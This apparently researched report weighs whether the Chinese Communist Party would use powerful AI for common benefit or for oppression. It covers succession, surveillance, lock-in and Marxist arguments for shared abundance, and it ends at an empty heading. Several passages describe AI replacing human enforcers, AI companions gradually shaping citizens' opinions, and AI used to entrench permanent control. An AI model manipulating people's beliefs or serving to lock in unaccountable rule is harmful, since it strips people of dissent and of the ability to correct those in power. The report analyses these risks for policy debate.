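# Would the Chinese Communist Party use a powerful AI for good or for oppression?

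## What is being asked, and who in China would decide

The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has governed China since 1949. It directs the state, the courts and the army, and it tolerates no rival for power. If the party also controlled an artificial intelligence far stronger than today's, it might use the technology to cure diseases and end poverty, to watch and silence everyone it rules, or to do some of both. Researchers, officials and AI executives disagree about which is more likely. They disagree about the aims of the party, which has about a hundred million members, not about the character of the 1.4 billion people it governs.

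Many people in this debate assume the answer. Tomás B. (2025) objected to this in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a short post from April of that year on LessWrong, a forum for discussing the risks of AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and USG for the United States government. Tomás B. wrote that prominent figures in American AI seem to "take as an axiom" that an American AGI would be better than a Chinese one. Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, asked whether anyone had written a justification for this assumption, what life would be like for a foreigner under each system, and why anybody should cheer for one over the other. The post drew 87 comments. In June 2026 another LessWrong post, *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, took up the same question.

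### How the question became urgent

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a New Generation AI Development Plan that aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces American fears of losing a race to this plan. Technology companies and military contractors soon cited China when they argued against regulation or for larger defence budgets. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. After the release of ChatGPT a month later, some officials came to believe that whoever reached AGI first would dominate permanently.

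The language then grew stronger. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". OpenAI, in its advice to the Trump administration, contrasted American AI built on democratic principles with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". People who use such slogans assume that the party would misuse AI, which is what Tomás B. had complained about. Transformer adds that some of them stood to gain contracts, investment or lighter rules. That is a reason to ask for their evidence, though it does not make them wrong about the party.

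It is also unclear how much the party wants powerful AI. AI Plus, the government's programme to spread AI through industry and public services, does not mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 includes only a promise to "explore development paths" towards it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the party has long seen AI as a tool for its near-term economic, political and social goals. The question is therefore what the party would do if it had such an AI. It could end up with one even without pursuing it, because the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they mean to build AGI.

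### What the question assumes

"AGI" has no agreed meaning, so this report uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts at nearly all mental work. Tomás B. also granted, for the sake of argument, that such an AI would serve the great power that owned it. This amounts to assuming obedient AI, meaning AI that reliably does whatever its controller intends. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee obedience in a very capable system, and Tomás B., a pessimist about AI in general, doubted that the assumption was the right way to see the matter. But without it, the party's intentions would hardly matter, since the AI might not carry them out.

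A decisive advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. In a comment on Tomás B.'s post, sanyer pointed out that whichever group controlled the strongest AI would also hold this advantage over everyone else in its own country. In China, that would include most members of the party.

Lock-in means that nobody, inside or outside, can change a regime or a set of values any longer. The possibility of lock-in makes this question different from whether a government is good or bad. China changed course sharply after Mao Zedong died in 1976, and rulers elsewhere have fallen when soldiers refused to shoot or officials stopped obeying. If obedient AI did the work of the soldiers and officials, such changes might no longer be possible, and whatever the controller wanted at that moment could last indefinitely.

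People who accept these terms still hold three different views. Some expect the party to use powerful AI to make its control complete and then permanent. Others expect it to share the gains while keeping firm control, because it bases its claim to govern on growth and order. Others think it matters little which government has the AI, either because no government could control it or because any government that could would be dangerous.

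### Words, wishes, institutions and lives

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating what Party leaders say they want, what they actually want, what their institutions would do with a powerful AI, and how people's lives would turn out.

Words are the easiest of these to collect. In People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the leaders attribute the party's success partly to its commitment to "seeking happiness for the Chinese people". The party could write that whatever it intended to do. Speeches on AI need the same care. In October 2018 Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, led a session on AI for the Politburo, the body of about two dozen senior leaders. According to a note accompanying DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the official report, experts lecture to the leaders at such sessions, but the leaders also use them to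 send signals to lower officials, reach agreement among themselves and improve their image. Xi asked for AI in education, medicine and care of the elderly, and in the same passage for its "deep application" in public security. Readers can therefore find support in the speech for expecting either a benevolent party or a police state.

Leaders' wishes are harder to establish because outsiders can only infer them from conduct, which can mislead when leaders are constrained. A leader who raises pensions may care about pensioners or fear them, and the two motives lead to different conduct only when the fear is gone.

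Institutions then distort what the leaders want as they carry it out. In a speech published in October 2026, Xi acknowledged that officials fail to apply some directives and misapply others, and he denounced those who proclaim loyalty while going their own way, as the Spanish news agency EFE reported in Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026). In the same report, researchers at the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, warned against mistaking Xi's dominance for omnipotence. At present this distortion makes both cruel and kind orders less effective. Obedient AI would probably remove much of it, and the wishes of top leaders would then be a better guide to the future than the behaviour of today's local officials. Institutions would still distort some orders to suit their own work, as when a police ministry looks for ways to use a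 new tool for policing.

How people's lives would turn out is a separate question from the party's aims. In the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, the party promised abundance, but its policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions. Conversely, rulers who care mostly about staying in power may build good hospitals if that helps them stay.

### What would count as benign, and what as oppressive

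In this report, a use of powerful AI is benign if people fare well by standards they would accept and can still object. It is oppressive if rulers use force, surveillance or fear to stop people living, speaking or organising as they would choose, and leave them no way to contest it.

Some people would drop the requirement about objecting. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a post on an effective altruism forum, takes a fairly utilitarian view, on which welfare is what ultimately matters. It concedes that the picture looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake. Even on the utilitarian view, there is a practical case for keeping the requirement. Complaints are one of the main ways a government learns that people are faring badly. And where the rulers control what people hear, acceptance proves little, because the rulers may have produced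 it.

A policy can be benign in its results and oppressive in its methods. Jackson Wagner, another commenter under Tomás B.'s post, used China's covid lockdowns as an example of a government putting the majority ahead of individual freedom. The lockdowns were much harsher than Western ones and arguably saved many lives. They also confined millions of people to their homes for weeks at a time, and those people had no vote or court they could use to refuse. In November 2022 crowds in several cities protested. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, and the police detained some of the protesters. People who agree on all these facts will still judge the episode differently, because they weigh the deaths averted against the confinement differently. A future with powerful AI could have the same mixture, with long and comfortable lives for most people and no way for any of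 them to change the government.

### Who would decide

Power in the party is concentrated at the top. The Central Committee is the party's broad leadership, and 162 full members and 117 alternates attended its meeting in October 2026. The Politburo makes decisions between those meetings. The highest body is the Politburo Standing Committee, which has seven members. Xi leads all three bodies and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The commission had seven members in 2022, but Infobae reported that Xi's purges have left it with two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who made his name in the anti-corruption campaign.

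These leaders oversee the bodies that would use powerful AI. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, and the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-espionage. The Cyberspace Administration of China polices online content and leads the regulation of AI services. It shares its staff with the office of a party commission that Xi chairs, so party and state are even less separate here than is usual in China.

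Companies are the most likely builders, though. DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba train their own models, and their heads have talked about reaching AGI. The law gives them little room to refuse the party. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Rules issued in 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion. Company law also requires firms to accommodate party cells on their premises. A company that resisted would have to take its case to courts that the party directs.

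Transformer found no concerted effort by the government to bring the country's computing power under its own control. If that stays true, a private firm would probably build the first powerful Chinese AI, and the party would have to recognise what the firm had made and then take control of it. No one knows how long that would take, but there is little doubt that the party could do it.

Xi would ultimately make a decision this important, so his age matters. *After Xi*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how he removed presidential term limits and dismantled power-sharing norms that had developed since the 1980s. He will be 74 when the next party congress meets in the autumn of 2027. In *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026), Tatlow forecasts that he will take a fourth term, barring ill health. That would keep him in office until 2032, when he will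 be 79.

Xi has named no successor. The Asia Society researchers see a dilemma in this, because an heir would gain power of his own, and Xi could not fully control or predict how he used it. In November 2026, the party's discipline commission opened an investigation into Chen Jining, the party chief of Shanghai, a post that has often led to the top leadership. He is the fourth sitting Politburo member to fall in the current five-year cycle, according to ABC News' *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026). The dissident Jianli Yang writes in *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum* (2026) that some observers had thought of Chen as a possible heir. The investigation fits the researchers' account, but the commission has not explained its reasons, so the link to the succession remains a guess.

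Who decides would therefore depend on when powerful AI arrives. Before 2032 it would most likely be Xi, so evidence about his character would bear directly on the answer. After that it would be a successor whom nobody can yet name. Jost and Mattingly (2025), in *After Xi*, call succession "a moment of peril" for any authoritarian regime, and recall the possibly baseless rumours of coup attempts that circulated in Beijing when Xi took over. Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* lists resignation, an elite rebellion, a military coup and sudden illness among the ways he could leave, and its author does not expect an orderly transfer. If the party already had powerful AI, rivals in a succession struggle would be fighting for control of it.

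Changes of leader have also been the party's main chance to change direction, as they were after Mao. Obedient AI might remove that chance if it arrived before the next one. Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, wrote before the October meeting that Xi can replace the men he purges but not the trust that is lost, and warned that he may grow more isolated. This is speculation, but a ruler in that position could find obedient AI easier to rely on than any colleague or heir.

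## The case that the party would use powerful AI to control people

People who expect the party to use AI for oppression start from the fact that every past dictatorship was limited by its need for people to carry out orders. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei writes that autocracies still need people to do their repressing, and that people have "limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper on competition with China, takes the same position. It argues that powerful AI may end the dependence on "human enforcers", and that this makes a party lead in AI one of the greatest threats to a good outcome.

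Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It competes with Chinese AI companies, and in the same paper it asks the American government to tighten controls on the chips they can get. But the argument doesn't depend on Anthropic, and a Chinese dissident had made much of the same argument three years earlier.

### How AI would replace the enforcers

A government that wants to stop people organising against it has to learn who is discontented, which takes informers, censors and officers who listen to phone calls. Officials then decide which suspects matter, and police detain them. If a crowd gathers anyway, soldiers have to face it. More officials watch the police and the soldiers.

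All these people have some leverage. An informer can keep quiet about a friend, and an official can lose a file or warn a suspect. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview posted on LessWrong, mentions soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could "slow-walk" them. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead it into Beijing against the protesters. The party court-martialled him and other commanders carried out the order, so a single refusal may achieve little. Refusals have more effect when they spread. In Moscow in August 1991, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the hardliners' coup collapsed within days.

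Surveillance by humans is also limited by the number of people it takes. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers by the end of its existence, in a country of 16 million. At the same ratio, China would need roughly 23 million people. The state would have to pay and supervise them, and any of them could leak information.

AI could take over surveillance first, because that work consists of reading and listening. Amodei imagines a system that reads all electronic communications and produces "a complete list of anyone who disagrees with the government", including people who never voiced their disagreement. The same data could be used to judge people. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described loyal AIs that assess every citizen for dissent, with near-perfect lie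 detection. Physical force would come last. Amodei expects it to come from swarms of armed drones, and Aschenbrenner from millions of robot police controlled by one leader, who would then face "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions".

Amodei also describes tools that no earlier secret police had. A personal AI companion that knew someone for years could gradually shape that person's opinions, leaving less dissent to punish. An AI strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could advise the ruler on how to combine the other tools.

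Some of these steps are closer than others. Arrests still require people, so police officers will keep some leverage until robots are capable and numerous. AI could weaken that leverage much sooner by monitoring officers, since an officer can tip off a suspect only if nobody notices. The change would be greater in the army, because a military AI loyal to one leader would not mutiny against unlawful orders. Human soldiers might, as the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours points out in *AI-enabled power grabs*.

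Some of the leverage would pass to the engineers who maintain the system and to whoever has the authority to command it. Amodei worries about too few "fingers on the button", meaning that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. A ruler who depended on so few people would be safer from crowds but more vulnerable to those few. In China, they might at first include the staff of a private company.

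Soon after the protests of November 2022, a Chinese machine-learning engineer active in dissident circles abroad described how AI could control people without robots. The engineer saw the covid controls as a first taste of rule by AI. An app told people where they could go, based on decisions made by a remote system, and anyone who objected got nowhere with the bureaucracy. Schools taught that an all-knowing government should decide for society as a whole and that obeying was honourable. Many of the people who enforced the rules from day to day believed this.

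The engineer suspected that the policy ended less because of protest than because local governments could no longer pay for it, and thought the same controls would be far cheaper to sustain in 2030. This account is less flattering to the enforcers than Amodei's. If many of them believed in the policy, their consciences were never much of a check, and the main limit was money, which AI would also make less of an obstacle.

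### Why they expect this of the party

The argument so far would apply to any government. Its proponents tie it to the party mostly by pointing to the party's record. Anthropic cites censorship, the repression of dissidents and the use of face recognition and biometric data against ethnic minorities in the western region of Xinjiang. It considers the party the regime most able to cement authoritarian rule with advanced AI, because no country except the United States has AI companies as well funded and talented as China's.

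For similar reasons, Amodei ranks the party first among the possible abusers of AI. It combines skill in AI with autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be "the default outcome within China". Democracies come second, because AI tools need so few operators that they could get around the safeguards that keep armies and spies from turning on citizens. AI companies, including his own, come fourth. He bases the ranking on what each could do and has done, and claims no special knowledge of what Chinese leaders plan.

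Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", then lists the tens of millions of deaths under Mao, the detention of a million Uyghurs and the crushing of a free Hong Kong. Mao's crimes are weaker evidence about the present leaders than the other two, which happened under Xi, but the party still feared losing power in all three cases.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that the worst brutality of totalitarian regimes came mainly from their wish to remake human nature, rather than from fear of losing power. Some people could not change as the regimes required. An aristocrat could not acquire working-class parents, and a Jew could not become an "Aryan", so the regimes built special prisons or turned to mass murder. A ruler with that ambition would not ease the repression once his power was secure. It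 is hard to say how much of that ambition survives in Beijing. In Xinjiang the authorities have tried to change what people believe and how they live. In most of the country the party asks people to comply more than to believe, although under Xi it has pushed its ideology harder in schools and universities.

The proponents also give less detail about life in China than their language suggests. In Anthropic's second scenario for 2028, Chinese AI is about level with American AI. The company warns that the best models would then enable "automated repression at scale", but most of what it describes is hacking, military strength and market share abroad. Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that leadership in AI would help decide between the rule of law and "social repression", but then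 spoke mainly about chips. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critique of Amodei, finds it strange that he calls for American weapons while conceding that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. That is a fair complaint about his foreign policy, but it doesn't answer his fears for people in China.

### Why such control might never end

The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. On the economics blog Econlib, Caplan (2005) noted that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell in under thirteen years. He asked whether such regimes are bound to be brief or were just unlucky. In a 2008 post on the same blog, he gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the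 risk much lower. Both estimates concern the whole world, not China, and Caplan described his as a guess and made it long before today's AI.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that an institution run by AI systems could pursue the same aims for millions of years. The aims of human institutions drift because their members die, forget and change their minds. AI systems could store a detailed statement of someone's values in many copies, compare the copies and repair any errors.

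Regimes have ended for several reasons, and obedient AI would affect some of these far more than others.

| What ended or changed the regime | Example | What obedient AI would do | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of the leader | China after Mao, 1976 | Prolong the leader's life, or enforce his instructions afterwards | A struggle over who commands the AI |
| Defection by enforcers | Moscow, August 1991 | Replace the people who could refuse | Engineers and the inner circle |
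| Popular revolt | East Germany, 1989 | Find the organisers before a crowd forms | Very little, once soldiers cannot defect |
| Outside pressure | Nazi Germany, 1945 | Strengthen the army and shut out foreign ideas | Rivals with comparable AI |
| A change of mind at the top | Gorbachev's reforms | Nothing directly | The ruler's freedom to loosen control |

Caplan thought succession was the key to a long-lived regime, and he most feared technology that would solve the problem of succession. Powerful AI might do so through medical research that keeps leaders alive, a possibility that is relevant now given Xi's age. If the ruler did die, an obedient AI would keep the regime in power but might not preserve its policies, because an heir who gained command of the AI could give it different orders. To preserve the policies too, the ruler would have to make the AI follow his old instructions over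 his living successor's orders, and anyone who hoped to succeed him would have good reason to stop him.

The sources disagree about whether a regime would have to overcome its foreign rivals to gain lasting control over its people. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on an effective altruism forum, argues that a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, and then end outside competition, internal resistance and social change. No totalitarian state has come close to doing this. Amodei thinks much less would be enough to trap people. If several powers had comparable AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to resist with. He compares the result to the rival empires of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A Chinese regime of that kind would be safe from revolt but could still lose a war, so it would be less certain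 to last than a world government.

Caplan argued that a closed state falls behind its rivals, so it has to let its future leaders learn from freer countries, and what they see there weakens their faith in the system. If powerful AI did the research, the party might be able to keep up without sending students abroad or letting its scientists read widely. Caplan did not have such AI in mind, but it would remove one of the main things he found reassuring.

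The path to change in the last row of the table is the hardest for any technology to close. Authoritarian governments have sometimes loosened their control over decades because their leaders wanted to. With obedient AI in place, everyone else could only hope that the leaders would choose to do this.

### What comfortable subjects would lose

A utilitarian could make the case even if secure rulers with powerful AI kept people healthy and prosperous, avoided another Great Leap Forward and put up with more grumbling than they do now. The average person might then live fairly well, but everyone would lose the moral progress that comes from open argument.

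Over recent centuries, people have come to take seriously the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and, to some extent, animals. The best possible future would probably require more changes like these, and might look very odd to anyone alive today. Such changes are less likely if a few leaders decide what others are allowed to argue for. If civilisation eventually becomes vast, the difference in value between a decent future and an excellent one could be larger than all the harm that repression does this century.

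In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner reaches a similar conclusion from doubt about his own values. He writes that he believes in freedom "because I don't know what the right values are", and that he trusts experiment and competition to correct mistakes. This version of the argument is more persuasive because it doesn't require showing that Western values are better.

The utilitarian form of the argument relies on the claim that most moral innovation began in the West. A critic could answer that these innovations are Western habits rather than progress, or that Chinese culture would produce different results under any government. Taiwan provides a test of the second objection, because it shares much of the mainland's cultural heritage but has democratic institutions, and it is far more liberal and pluralistic. In 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage, after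 decades of campaigning and a ruling by its constitutional court. So Chinese culture does not rule out moral change of this kind, and the party's system of government is a likelier obstacle.

Taiwan is only one case, however, and an unusual one. It is an island of about 23 million people, richer per head than the mainland and long dependent on American protection. It also spent 38 years under martial law and one-party rule, until 1987. Its later change shows that authoritarian government need not end moral progress if people can eventually escape it, but lock-in would prevent them from escaping.

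The party made a large moral advance by decree in 1950, when its Marriage Law banned arranged marriage and concubinage and gave women the right to divorce. But Chinese writers and students had openly debated those ideas in the 1910s and 1920s, before the party held power. A dictatorship can impose a moral idea faster than a democracy can agree on one, if people have already been free to think of it and argue for it. Powerful AI could supply moral arguments of its own, but an obedient one would supply whichever arguments its controller wanted to hear.

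### Jeffrey Ding's reply

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responded to the company's paper two weeks later in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (ChinAI, 2026). Ding, a former evangelical, compares the paper to religious dogma and questions seven of its assumptions.

Ding shares the worry about AI surveillance, but he calls it "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to repression becoming entrenched around the world. He sees this reasoning as technological determinism, the belief that a technology dictates its users' politics. Americans once expected the internet to spread democracy, and Ding thinks Anthropic is repeating the mistake in the other direction. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who observe that the internet failed to liberate China, Russia and Iran, and doubt that a more controlled internet would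 increase repression by governments that had not already embraced authoritarianism. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* supports Ding on a related point, arguing that neither country is likely to hold a large enough lead for long enough to spread its values across the world unchallenged.

These are good reasons to doubt that Chinese AI would make other countries repressive. They apply much less to China, where the government is already authoritarian and AI would make its existing aims easier to achieve. The internet is also a poor precedent for Ding's argument here, since it failed to liberate China partly because the party turned it into a tool of censorship and surveillance.

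Ding's argument about speed applies more directly. Anthropic expects a regime to deploy new military capabilities "in weeks, not years". In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that they spread slowly. Electrification took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. China has been slower than the United States, and its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Ding adds that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic now says 2028.

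Ding considers whether AI could break the pattern by speeding up its own development. He points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. They had to reorganise their work around the AI, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up its bad output. Ding argues that if three people needed that much adjustment, an economy or an army will need far more.

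A reader who admires Ding's book replied under the post that Ding barely engages with the prospect of massive improvement on a short timeline. The reader has a point. The Friday clean-ups show the limits of one generation of tools, and the tools have been improving quickly. In January 2026 Amodei reported that AI was writing all or nearly all the code of some Anthropic engineers. Even if forecasts slip by a year or two, they still predict large improvements soon. A sufficiently capable AI could also help with its own adoption by redesigning the organisation that was adopting it, which electricity could not do. Writing about jobs, Amodei says that slow diffusion will "merely buy us time", and the same would hold for policing.

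The state might also adopt AI for repression before it spreads through the wider economy. Cloud computing spreads when millions of firms each decide to pay for it, whereas China's police ministry is a single large buyer with a strong motive, and it already has the cameras and the data. Ding's evidence on armies is more relevant here, and it suggests that security forces can also be slow to adopt new technology. But that evidence comes from technologies that people had to learn to use, so it may be a poor guide to one that could run itself.

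Ding also objects that Anthropic offers only two futures, a commanding American lead or authoritarian dominance. He notes that the two countries' industries are too entangled for a purely American or purely Chinese AI system. Perplexity, an American AI company, has for example offered its users the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, made by Moonshot, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove its censorship.

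He does not describe any other scenarios, but one is easy to imagine. Chinese AI stays close to the frontier and the police use it heavily, but for another ten or fifteen years the party still needs millions of officials and officers to govern. Xi would probably leave office during that time. His successor would inherit much better surveillance than any earlier Chinese leader had, along with enforcers who could still refuse an order.

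## The case that the party would use powerful AI for the common good

Most people who expect the party to use powerful AI well don't deny what it did in Xinjiang or Hong Kong. Some think a communist party has more reason than a private company to share what machines produce. Others point to the party's need to show results, or to a Chinese tradition of judging rulers by how their people fare. These arguments are independent, so someone who thinks the party stopped being communist decades ago could still believe it has to keep people prosperous.

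### Abundance under a communist party

In a comment on Tomás B.'s post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a user called sammyboiz made the ideological argument. Over the last fifty years or so, sammyboiz wrote, the gains from American productivity went to the very rich while workers' wages stagnated. Powerful AI would continue this trend, leaving most Americans with a basic income at best. The party, in sammyboiz's view, keeps its capitalists under control, so it would be more likely to create "fully automated luxury communism", in which machines do the work and everyone shares the product. The commenter considered fair distribution at least a hundred times as important as American free speech, but admitted to not knowing much about Xi.

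Feng Xiang, a Chinese legal scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had made a fuller case in 2018 in *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism*. He argues that markets are tolerable, if unequal, as long as industry gives most people jobs. In his view, once robots do the work, their owners collect the income and everyone else loses their wages, so the state has to step in. He wants it to own the core AI systems outright and to forbid any person or company from holding cutting-edge technology exclusively. AI would then free most people from wage labour, which he calls the dream of communism.

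Feng trusted China to do this partly because the state monitored companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which did not regard themselves as beyond social control. In November 2020 regulators halted Ant Group's share offering, days after the company's founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. This shows that the party can restrain a billionaire, but not whether it would give his profits to the public.

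Other Chinese Marxists emphasize ownership. Yang Tianyu, in *The Distribution Paradox of Capitalist Intelligentization and Its Alternatives* (2026), denies that AI causes inequality by itself. Under private ownership, employers use it to set the pace of work, for example through sensors in a wristwatch, and to scatter workers so that they cannot bargain together. Yang thinks the same machines could serve both efficiency and fairness under socialist ownership. But Chinese food-delivery platforms also manage their riders by algorithm, so communist party rule has not so far protected workers from this treatment.

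Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, describes a more specific mechanism in Pearls and Irritations' *China’s AI boom is reviving Marxist economics* (2026). He has talked with Chinese economists who accept Marx's theory that only human labour creates value. On this theory, automation makes goods cheaper until profits disappear, and capitalists then move their money out of industry and into property and other assets that yield rent. A state that did not need profits could keep automating until goods were almost free. This conclusion does not depend on Marx's theory of value, since any private firm has little reason to keep making a product it can no longer sell at a profit, while a government could go on producing it because people needed it.

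### Whether AI could make planning work

Feng also expects AI to deliver "a planned economy that actually works". Economists have argued for a century about whether that is possible. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that planners without market prices cannot tell whether steel is worth more in a bridge or in a tractor. Friedrich Hayek later added that much of what a planner needs to know is scattered among millions of people, who reveal it only by buying and selling. Socialists answered that better computers would eventually solve the problem. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) recounts how Jack Ma took up this hope and predicted that data would revive planning, after a century in which people had come to see the market as the best system.

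In *China Should Learn From History Before Embracing AI* (2018), the economist Xu Chenggang replied that planners can only copy industries that already exist, and that every technological revolution so far has come from entrepreneurs competing with each other. In another essay, Xu warned that people who think the newest technology surpasses everything humanity has learned sometimes rush to replace whole economic systems, often with disastrous results.

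Xu was writing about the AI of 2018, which could sort data but could not invent much. Powerful AI could do its own research and try many designs at once, so his point about innovation would be weaker. OscarD, who wrote *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, thinks superintelligence could make central planning competitive with markets for the first time, but conceded in the comments that the economy might also become so much more complicated that markets would still be useful. A commenter expected decisions to stay spread out, but among copies of one central AI that all shared its values. Such an economy might run very well, but it would have no independent employers, newspapers or banks.

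The state could share the gains from AI without planning the economy. It could tax AI companies, or own them, and let people spend their share in ordinary shops. Feng could therefore be right about who should own the machines even if he is wrong about planning.

### Whether ideology predicts conduct

The party has kept its name while changing almost everything about how the economy works. It forced farmers into communes in the 1950s and broke the communes up in the early 1980s. It abolished private business, brought it back, and in the early 2000s began admitting entrepreneurs as members. But it never gave up its monopoly on power. The China specialist Nicholas Bequelin points out in *Shooting the Suns* (2026) that the constitution forbids anyone to contest the party's leadership. Communist ideology is therefore better evidence that the party would control powerful AI than that it would share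 the proceeds.

Some Chinese Marxists are sceptical. An economics professor told Varoufakis that most colleagues "pay only lip service to Marxism". Several economists who take Marx seriously told him in early 2025 that they saw the country's huge trade surplus as the product of a class war on workers in China and the West, which only capitalists were winning. In 2018 the police detained Marxist students who had gone to support factory workers trying to form a union.

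Xi may believe more of communist doctrine than his recent predecessors did. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Xi Jinping* argues that communist parties choose leaders for being good communists, and that outsiders are wrong to see only a struggle for power. In this reader's account, Xi rose because he championed the idea that the country needed a strong leader to reform its government. That would make him a sincere believer in strong leadership, but he could hold that belief without caring much about equality.

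Jackson Wagner called Xi "a mixed bag". He thinks Xi truly believes in parts of the socialist dream, and cites Xi's campaigns against corruption and for common prosperity, the party's slogan for narrowing gaps in income and wealth. But Wagner also cites the repression in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong, and Xi's opposition to "welfarism", Xi's term for benefits that might make people lazy. Xi has told young people to "eat bitterness", or endure hardship, to build character. In downturns he has preferred funding strategic industries to giving consumers money.

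Wagner suggests that Xi might or might not drop his objection to welfare once AI had made the country rich enough to afford it. It depends on why he objects. Abundance would resolve a worry about the budget, but it would make the problem worse if he thinks idleness ruins people, because almost everyone in a fully automated economy would be idle by his standards. He might then make people work for their share of the wealth, or attach other conditions to it, even though nobody needed the work.

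Di Dongsheng teaches international relations at Renmin University in Beijing and often exchanges views with government officials. In *China's AI Strategy* (2025), he agrees that AI is pushing productivity towards the communist stage Marx imagined, but fears that it is also dividing humanity into people who control AI and people whom it controls. The controllers would live long and healthy lives, while the rest would be poor, ignorant and sick, inside "an illusion carefully designed for them". Di judges whether a country is socialist, capitalist or only pretending to be socialist by the gap between these two groups, whatever its ruling party calls itself. Public ownership proves little by this test, because a state could own every data centre and still reserve the best of what they produced for a few thousand families.

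### A party that governs by results

One argument is that the party would share the gains from AI out of self-interest, even without kindness or a belief in Marxism. The argument relies on performance legitimacy, a claim to rule based on results such as growth and order rather than elections. For more than forty years the party has justified its rule largely by raising living standards. If AI put hundreds of millions of people out of work and the party let them sink into poverty, it would wreck its best argument for governing.

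Bequelin recounts that Mao promised in 1957 to overtake Britain, then put ideology above science and persecuted scientists. Deng Xiaoping, who took charge in 1978, made science and technology central to developing farming, industry and defence. Beijing's subway reflected the change. The army had built Line 1 for civil defence against a Soviet attack, and for a time kept it for its own use. Line 2 opened to the public in 1984 at a fare of about 3.5 US cents, and one of its stations had a mural of the compass, gunpowder, paper and printing. The country later built 40,000 kilometres of high-speed railway in under sixteen years. For most citizens, Bequelin writes, "progress is tangible" in their homes, hospitals and schools as well as in transport.

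The party's leaders would probably spread powerful AI widely, because spreading earlier technologies has worked for them. They have also backed down when a policy's results were bad enough to bring crowds onto the streets, as they did with covid controls in 2022.

However, Bequelin finds little in Chinese society that could hold the state to account. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that countries prosper in the long run only when a strong state faces a strong society. Chinese people gained much personal freedom as the private economy grew, but the party has always stopped them from organising independently, and it controls the press and the universities. It therefore has great influence over what counts as a good result and what people hear about failures. It could also change the standard to military strength or national pride, which a government can deliver while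 households lack what they need.

Obedient AI would make performance legitimacy a much weaker constraint on the party than it is now. The party has to keep people satisfied today because it fears revolt and needs them to work and pay taxes. If machines did both the work and the policing, neither reason would apply. Performance legitimacy would still constrain the party while AI was taking over jobs but could not yet replace the police. The party might introduce generous payments in that period, but nobody could stop it from withdrawing them later.

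The best reply is that the party could be generous with only a small share of its wealth. If powerful AI made the economy ten times as large, the party could use a tenth of the total to give every citizen today's average income and keep the rest for the army, space travel or its own members. A ruler would need only slight goodwill, or a slight dislike of seeing people starve, to keep everyone in reasonable comfort.

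Oil states offer a rough comparison, because oil brings their rulers money without much work from the population. The monarchs of Qatar and Kuwait have paid for generous public services and secure jobs for their citizens, though not for most of the migrants who do the hard labour. In Equatorial Guinea the president's family grew very rich while most of the population stayed poor, which shows that rulers who can easily afford to be generous aren't always generous. All of these rulers have still had to worry about coups or neighbours, so a fully secure ruler would probably be less constrained than they have been.

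### Rule by the able

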